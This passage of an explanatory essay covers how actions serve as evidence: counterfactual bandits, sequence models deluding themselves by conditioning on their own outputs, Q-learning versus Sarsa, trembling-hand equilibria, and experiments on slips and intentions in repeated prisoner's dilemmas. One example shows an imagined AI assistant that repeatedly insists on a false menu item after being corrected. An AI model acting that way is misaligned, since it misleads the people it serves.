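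These authors call the 45% a counterfactual quantity, and they quote Dawid's earlier remark that nobody can ever observe counterfactuals. In Dawid's terms, the 45% is merely hypothetical, because the experimenter interrupts the gambler before she has played, so the supposition contradicts no known outcome. The choice of word does not affect the experiment or its result.

*Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2026) treats these split settings as actions that an agent can choose. In its example, a doctor hears a patient describe her symptoms, while an AI tool receives a different version, perhaps with exaggeration removed. The hospital can then test which combination leads to the best treatment. In a small numerical model, one variable feeds into two processes. If both receive the same value, the best setting of that variable has an expected reward of about 0.24, and sending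 them different values raises this to more than 0.8. The number of possible actions grows quickly, so the paper also shows how to discard those that can't be optimal. Park and Lee's *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) revises these results and requires the user to state which split settings an experimenter can produce. Some can be written down but not carried out, such as one in which a patient's liver responds to one dose and the rest of her body to another.

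### Models that learn from their own outputs

A gambler's inclination is evidence about the lights because the lights influence it. An action can only be evidence about a hidden fact if there is some such connection, and a machine-learning model can go wrong by assuming a connection that doesn't exist. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this error in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Engineers can train such a model on records of an expert at work and then let it act by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next.

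The paper's simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right box, and the model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model then has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is:

1. It predicts that the expert would open each box with probability one half, so it picks one at random, say box 1.
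2. It adds "opened box 1" to its record and conditions on it, as it would if the expert had made the choice.
3. In the training data, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so P(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = 1.
4. The model now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The real chance is still one half.

The paper calls this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model should treat its own choice as an intervention, so that P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2. It should still condition on what it finds in the box, because that depends on where the prize is. Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, had already argued that an agent must distinguish its actions from its observations because they call for different changes in belief.

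Opening the box would soon correct this mistake, but in a longer task the delusion can survive contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own play as the expert's, the play multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The loss multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. Together they double the odds, so each losing play makes the model more confident that machine 3 is the best. Ten losses in a row would raise the probability from 20% to above 99%. If the model treats its play as an intervention, only the loss counts, and a single loss lowers the probability from 20% to about 8%.

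The paper reports three runs of 20 plays with each method. When the model conditioned on its own plays, it settled on the wrong machine in two runs, and in one of these it chose the same bad machine in 19 of its 20 plays. When it treated its plays as interventions, it tried more machines at first and then mostly played the best one in all three runs. Three runs are few, but the calculation of the odds explains the pattern.

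For language models, the hidden fact might be something that the writers of the training text knew and the model does not. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, explaining that the menu has tacos, but it returns to cheeseburgers each time he asks again. If the assistant conditions on its own earlier statement, it is treating a guess as the report of someone who had read the menu. The danger is smaller when the conversation contains enough information to determine the hidden fact, as the paper suggests is true of many applications.

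People seem to have a safeguard against a similar confusion. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount the sensations that the movement causes. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

A model that receives a plain stream of text has no such label on its own words, so it has to learn the distinction in training. In the paper's proposed method, the model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what he would have done at that point, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. The model's own action stays in the record, but it doesn't help predict what the expert will do, so the model learns not to treat it as evidence.

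This requires an expert who is available during training. Recordings are not enough, because once the model departs from what the expert did, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording.

A later paper by Raymond Douglas and colleagues, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), found that training a model again on the results of its own actions removes the delusion. It also identified a related problem in which a model trained on imperfect agents can be too cautious, because it chooses its present action as if its future actions will be as poor as theirs. Whether that caution is a fault depends on how the agent will actually behave later.

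### Walking along a cliff

The same question separates two standard algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate it in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* with a grid four squares high and twelve wide. The program must get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start.

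The program makes its best-looking move 90% of the time and explores the other 10%, moving in a random direction. For each square s and move a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will get if it makes that move. After a move that brings a reward r and leads to a new square s′, it shifts the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r plus the highest value of Q(s′, b) for any next move b.
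- Sarsa uses r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the move that the program really makes next.

Q-learning therefore computes its target as if every later move will be the best one available. Sarsa's target includes the random moves, because a′ is sometimes one of them. One move in ten is random, and along the edge one random move in four leads off the cliff, so the chance of falling there is 2.5% per move. Because only Sarsa takes this risk into account, it goes up to the far side of the grid, while Q-learning takes the shortest route, right beside the cliff.

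| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Route it learns | 13 moves, along the edge | 17 moves, away from the edge |
| Total reward with no random moves | −13 | −17 |
| Total reward with 10% random moves | about −50 | about −25 |

The edge route has 11 squares from which a random move can send the program over the cliff, so the chance of crossing without a fall is about 0.975¹¹, or 76%. The program falls about once for every three times it reaches the goal, which explains most of the difference between −13 and −50.

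Q-learning's route is better if the engineers plan to switch off exploration after training, but Sarsa's route is better if the random moves will continue. If the engineers gradually reduce exploration to zero, Sarsa also ends up on the short route.

Sarsa accounts for random moves in the future but not for the chance that the present move will be random, because Q(s, a) is the value of actually making move a. One could correct this by ranking intentions, where the value of intending a is 0.9 × Q(s, a) plus 0.1 times the average of Q(s, ·) over all four directions. The second term is the same for every intended move, so the correction never changes the program's choice.

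The result is different if the random moves come from faulty hardware instead of exploration. Suppose a robot uses Q-learning, and its wheels send it in a random direction 10% of the time. If the software records the commands it gave, the command to move right along the edge will sometimes end in a fall. The estimates for that command then include the risk, and the robot learns to keep away from the cliff. If the software records the movements the wheels made, it will learn that moving right is safe and only moving down is dangerous. It will then send the robot along the edge as if the robot will never move down there.

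## Mistakes and intentions in games

Engineers can choose whether a robot's log records its commands or its movements. Someone dealing with another person usually sees only that person's actions, and has to respond without knowing which were slips. Game theorists first used hypothetical slips to test predictions about rational players, and later studied real slips in repeated games.

### Trembling hands

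A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Some combinations are equilibria only because the players are certain of what the others will do. Suppose Ann and Ben each press a green or a red button, without seeing what the other does.

| | Ben presses green | Ben presses red |
|---|---|---|
| Ann presses green | $1 each | nothing |
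| Ann presses red | nothing | nothing |

Ann and Ben are in equilibrium if both press green. They are also in equilibrium if both press red, because if Ben is certain to press red, Ann gets nothing whatever she does. But green weakly dominates red for Ann, meaning it is never worse for her and is better if Ben presses green.

Now suppose that when Ben intends to press red, there is a small chance t that he presses green by accident. Pressing green then earns Ann t dollars on average, or one cent if t is 1%, while pressing red still earns her nothing. However small t is, she does better by aiming for green, and the same is true of Ben. Both aiming for red is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but both aiming for green still is.

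The economist Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a general test. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme 2002) explains that Selten assumed a player making a choice suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability. An unspecified mechanism then picks her action, and each action has some chance of being picked. Like a program's random exploratory moves, these slips are equally likely whatever she intends. They therefore don't affect what she should aim for now, but they matter because the other players have to allow for them.

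*Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) uses these slips to define a perfect equilibrium, now often called a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. A combination of strategies is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in a sequence of games that differ from the original only in having slips, with the probability of a slip shrinking towards zero. Every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, and when players choose once and simultaneously, no player uses a weakly dominated strategy in such an equilibrium. Like exploration, the slips give every action some probability, but players in the original game don't have to make any of these mistakes.

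### Costly mistakes

A combination of strategies passes Selten's test if it survives one pattern of vanishing slips, even an odd one. Add a black button to the game. If one player presses black, both lose $9 when the other presses green, $7 when the other presses red, and $10 when the other also presses black. Nobody would press black on purpose. But suppose Ben intends to press red, and slips to green with probability g and to black with probability b. For Ann,

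- green is worth g − 9b
- red is worth −7b.

She should aim for green only if g is more than twice b. If both slips have a probability of 1%, green is worth −8 cents and red −7 cents, so she should aim for red. Both players aiming for red is therefore a perfect equilibrium of the larger game, although adding a button nobody wants to press seems a poor reason to accept that equilibrium.

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, introduced a stricter test, proper equilibrium, in which players are much less likely to make worse mistakes. If one action would be worse for a player than another, the probability that she performs it must be at most a small fraction of the probability that she performs the better one, and this fraction also shrinks towards zero. When both players intend red, slipping to green costs Ben almost nothing, while slipping to black costs him about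 $7. So b must be far smaller than g, which makes Ann prefer green, and the red equilibrium fails the test. Myerson showed that every proper equilibrium is perfect and that one always exists.

The surviving equilibria therefore depend on which mistakes the theorist allows. People may take more care when more is at stake, but real slips also depend on habits and the layout of buttons. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made an easy mistake that could seriously harm the patient. Myerson's rule is more plausible as a standard for ideally careful players than as a description of real slips.

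### What an unexpected move reveals

In Selten's model, slips at different choices are independent, so if Ann makes one strange move, Ben has no reason to expect another. An example adapted from van Damme shows how much depends on this assumption. Ann can stop, which gives both players $2, or continue. If she continues, she chooses top or bottom while Ben chooses left or right.

| After Ann continues | Ben chooses left | Ben chooses right |
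|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses top | Ann $3, Ben $1 | Ann $1, Ben $0 |
| Ann chooses bottom | Ann $0, Ben $1 | Ann $0, Ben $2 |

Top is better for Ann whatever Ben does. If he expects top, he should choose left, and she should continue and collect $3.

But suppose Ben expected Ann to stop, and she continues. He might conclude that she is confused and will probably choose bottom. Right is worth $2 times the probability that she chooses bottom, so he prefers it if that probability is above one half. If Ann foresees this, she expects only $1 from continuing, so she stops. This reasoning fails if slips are independent, because after a single accident Ben should still expect her to choose top.

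Van Damme reports a long dispute about whether players should continue to assume that the others are rational after one of them makes an irrational move. Philip Reny argued that the players can no longer take each other's rationality for granted after such a move. Ken Binmore thought that people depart from perfect rationality in systematic ways, which theorists should model explicitly. Robert Aumann defended the assumption of continued rationality as coherent in games where players can see every earlier move. But a coherent assumption can still be implausible, because a real player's mistake is often evidence that the player is tired or has misunderstood the rules. Selten's trembles don't provide such evidence, because he designed them to test equilibria.

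A player may also have to allow for her own later slips. Suppose Ann can finish a task herself or hand it to Ben, and she gets $1 if whoever does it makes no mistake. If she would slip 2% of the time and Ben 1%, handing it over is worth 99 cents and keeping it 98 cents. Handing it over therefore passes Selten's test when the test is applied to each choice separately. But the plan "keep it and do it correctly" guarantees her $1 if she carries it out, so it weakly dominates handing it over. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that perfect equilibria avoid dominated strategies when players choose complete plans at the start, but not always when they choose one move at a time.

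Van Damme's alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, has each player allow for other people's mistakes but not her own. This is reasonable if the mistakes are imaginary, but if they are real, Ann would be ignoring a danger she knows about. Similarly, Q-learning sends a program along the edge of a cliff because its value estimates don't account for the program's future random moves.

### How one slip starts a feud

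In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with slips, players sometimes make a move they did not intend. Ann and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy works well without slips, but suppose both players use it and Ann defects by accident in round 2.

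| Round | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects by accident | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | defects | cooperates |
| 5 | cooperates | defects |

They continue to alternate until someone slips again, and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If Ann then cooperates by accident when due to retaliate, both go back to cooperating. If Ben instead defects by accident in that round, both defect until the next slip. When each player's slips are independent and equally likely in every round, the four combinations of moves occur equally often in the long run, so the average is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing a coin. If slips are rarer, retaliation starts later but also lasts longer, so the long-run average stays the same.

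*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies: generosity, contrition and a strategy called Pavlov.

A generous player sometimes lets a defection pass. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a version in which she retaliates against only two thirds of defections. After a slip, each player who is due to retaliate has a one-third chance of ending the feud, so there are two retaliations on average. The drawback is that a partner who always defects gets 5 points in a third of the rounds and 1 in the rest, averaging 2.33 instead of the 1 he would get against strict tit-for-tat.

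A player using contrite tit-for-tat accepts punishment for her own accidental defection. Boerlijst and colleagues define the rule by giving each player a good or bad standing. A player is in good standing if in the last round she cooperated, or if she defected while she was in good standing and her partner was not. Any other defection puts her in bad standing. A player following the rule cooperates unless she is in good standing and her partner is not.

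| Round | Ann | Ben | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by accident | cooperates | Ann bad, Ben good |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | both good |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | both good |

Ben defects once in retaliation and Ann doesn't retaliate, so each gets 5 points over the first two rounds instead of 6. A partner who always defects gains nothing extra from her contrition, because he is the one in bad standing.

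Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and otherwise defects. After Ann's slip the moves differ, so both players defect once. Their moves then match, and both return to cooperation. But against someone who always defects, Pavlov cooperates every other round.

| Strategy | After one slip, if both players use it | Average against a partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|
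| Tit-for-tat | Feud lasts until another slip | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Two retaliations on average | 0.67 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 1 |
| Pavlov | One round in which both defect | 0.5 |

Wu and Axelrod found that generosity worked best among players who had not adapted to slips, while contrition worked best among those who had. Pavlov did well only against some opponents.

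Contrition requires Ann to know that she defected by mistake. If she thinks she cooperated in round 1, Ben's retaliation looks unprovoked, so she retaliates in round 3. Ben thinks they have already settled the matter, so he treats this as a fresh offence, and they keep taking turns retaliating, as two tit-for-tat players would. Boerlijst and colleagues found that the strategy is robust to mistakes in carrying out a move but not to mistakes in perceiving one.

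Ben, on the other hand, doesn't need to know what Ann intended. The moves would have been the same if she had defected on purpose and then accepted his retaliation. With generosity, the players need to know even less, since neither has to recognise a slip. Both remedies restore cooperation without revealing anyone's intentions, but one punishes accidents and the other tolerates some deliberate defections.

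### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people handle these mistakes. They had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at a Harvard laboratory. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they had the information that contrition requires.

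Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session. In the last four games of a session, people cooperated 32% of the time when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, and 49%, 61% and 59% of the time when it was 2, 2.5 and 4 times the cost. At the highest ratio, the experimenters also tried other slip rates. People cooperated 78% of the time with no slips and 82% with a slip rate of 1/16, so only fairly frequent slips reduced cooperation much.

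The experimenters estimated how many people used each strategy by fitting a list of strategies to the recorded choices. At the highest ratio and a slip rate of 1/8, about 63% of players used lenient strategies, which overlook a first defection. The most common of these was tit-for-two-tats, used by 20% of players, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Another 7% used ordinary tit-for-tat, and 23% always defected. After a partner's first defection, people kept cooperating 66% of the time, compared with 42% when there were no slips. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

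Bayes' rule suggests that this was sensible. Suppose nine partners in ten intend to cooperate in every round and the tenth always intends to defect. With a slip rate of 1/8, the chance that a first defection is an accident is

(0.9 × 1/8) / (0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 7/8) ≈ 56%.

If the partner defects in the next round too, the chance that both were accidents is only about 16%. Waiting for a second defection separates the two kinds of partner fairly well. But a cunning partner can exploit this rule by defecting every other round, since they will then rarely defect twice in a row. Au and Nau (2006) studied the same problem in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* for computer programs that must judge an opponent from its executed moves.

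FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication attempt, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. The study is better evidence for leniency than against contrition, because the 20 strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues considered didn't include contrite tit-for-tat.

### When players can see intentions

In *It's the thought that counts*, the same three researchers (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) kept the 7/8 chance of another round and the 1/8 chance of a slip, but showed players both the move their partner had intended and the one the computer carried out. They compared these games with games in which intentions were hidden and with games without slips. The cooperation rates are again from the last four games of each session.

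| Benefit divided by cost | No slips | Slips, intentions hidden | Slips, intentions visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 49% | 32% | 60% |
| 4 | 78% | 59% | 75% |

When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation returned to roughly the level of games without slips. The gain was larger at the low ratio, as theory predicts. At that ratio, always defecting is the only equilibrium if intentions are hidden, because too many accidents lead to punishment. Players who can see intentions can limit punishment to deliberate defections, which makes cooperation an equilibrium too.

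Most players responded to intentions. When a partner's intended and executed moves differed, the player's next choice matched the intention 82% of the time. An estimated 77% of players at the low ratio and 69% at the high ratio used strategies that ignored executed moves. Players also used simpler strategies when intentions were visible. The share of cooperative strategies that relied on nothing earlier than the previous round rose from 43% with hidden intentions to 74% at the low ratio and 81% at the high ratio with visible ones. Players apparently no longer needed a long record to infer their partner's intentions.

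A minority of players also reacted to the executed move. At the low ratio, about 15% of players were punitive and counted an accidental defection against their partner. At the high ratio, about 19% were tolerant and forgave an intended defection if it was executed as cooperation. Slips are independent of intentions in this design, so players learn nothing further about a partner's intentions from the executed move. Punishing an accident could still make sense for a player who expected her partner to react to it, or who disliked falling behind. Both groups earned nearly as much as players who looked only at intentions.

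The comparison has some weaknesses. The games with hidden intentions came from the earlier study, which used a different method to match players with new partners, although a later review of almost 40,000 observations found that the matching method made no difference to cooperation. Each version with visible intentions had only two sessions. The wording of the instructions may also have contributed to the result. In an online follow-up with 96 people, those who read that the computer sometimes changed a move rated a bad result as less intentional (an average of 2.27 on a seven-point scale) than those who read that each choice led to a lottery (3.33).

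### When players can only say what they intended

Outside a laboratory, people can rarely observe what a partner intended. Rand and colleagues mention hedge funds as an exception, since investors may see both the positions a manager took and how they turned out. More often, people have to rely on the partner's own account, and someone who defected deliberately has an incentive to call it an accident.

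How much such a statement is worth depends on how often defectors lie. In the example with nine cooperative partners in ten, a first defection has a 56% chance of being an accident. Suppose that everyone who slips says so, and that a fraction m of deliberate defectors make the same excuse. The chance of an accident, given the excuse, is then

0.56 / (0.56 + 0.44 × m).

If no deliberate defector lies, the excuse is conclusive. If a quarter of them lie, the chance that the defection was a mistake is about 84%. If they all lie, the chance is 56%, the same as without the excuse.

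In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players tell their partners which move they intended, in games where the computer sometimes changed the move. Partners could not verify these messages. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. Messages increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was twice the cost, but reduced it when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, a ratio at which seeing a partner's real intentions had nearly doubled cooperation.
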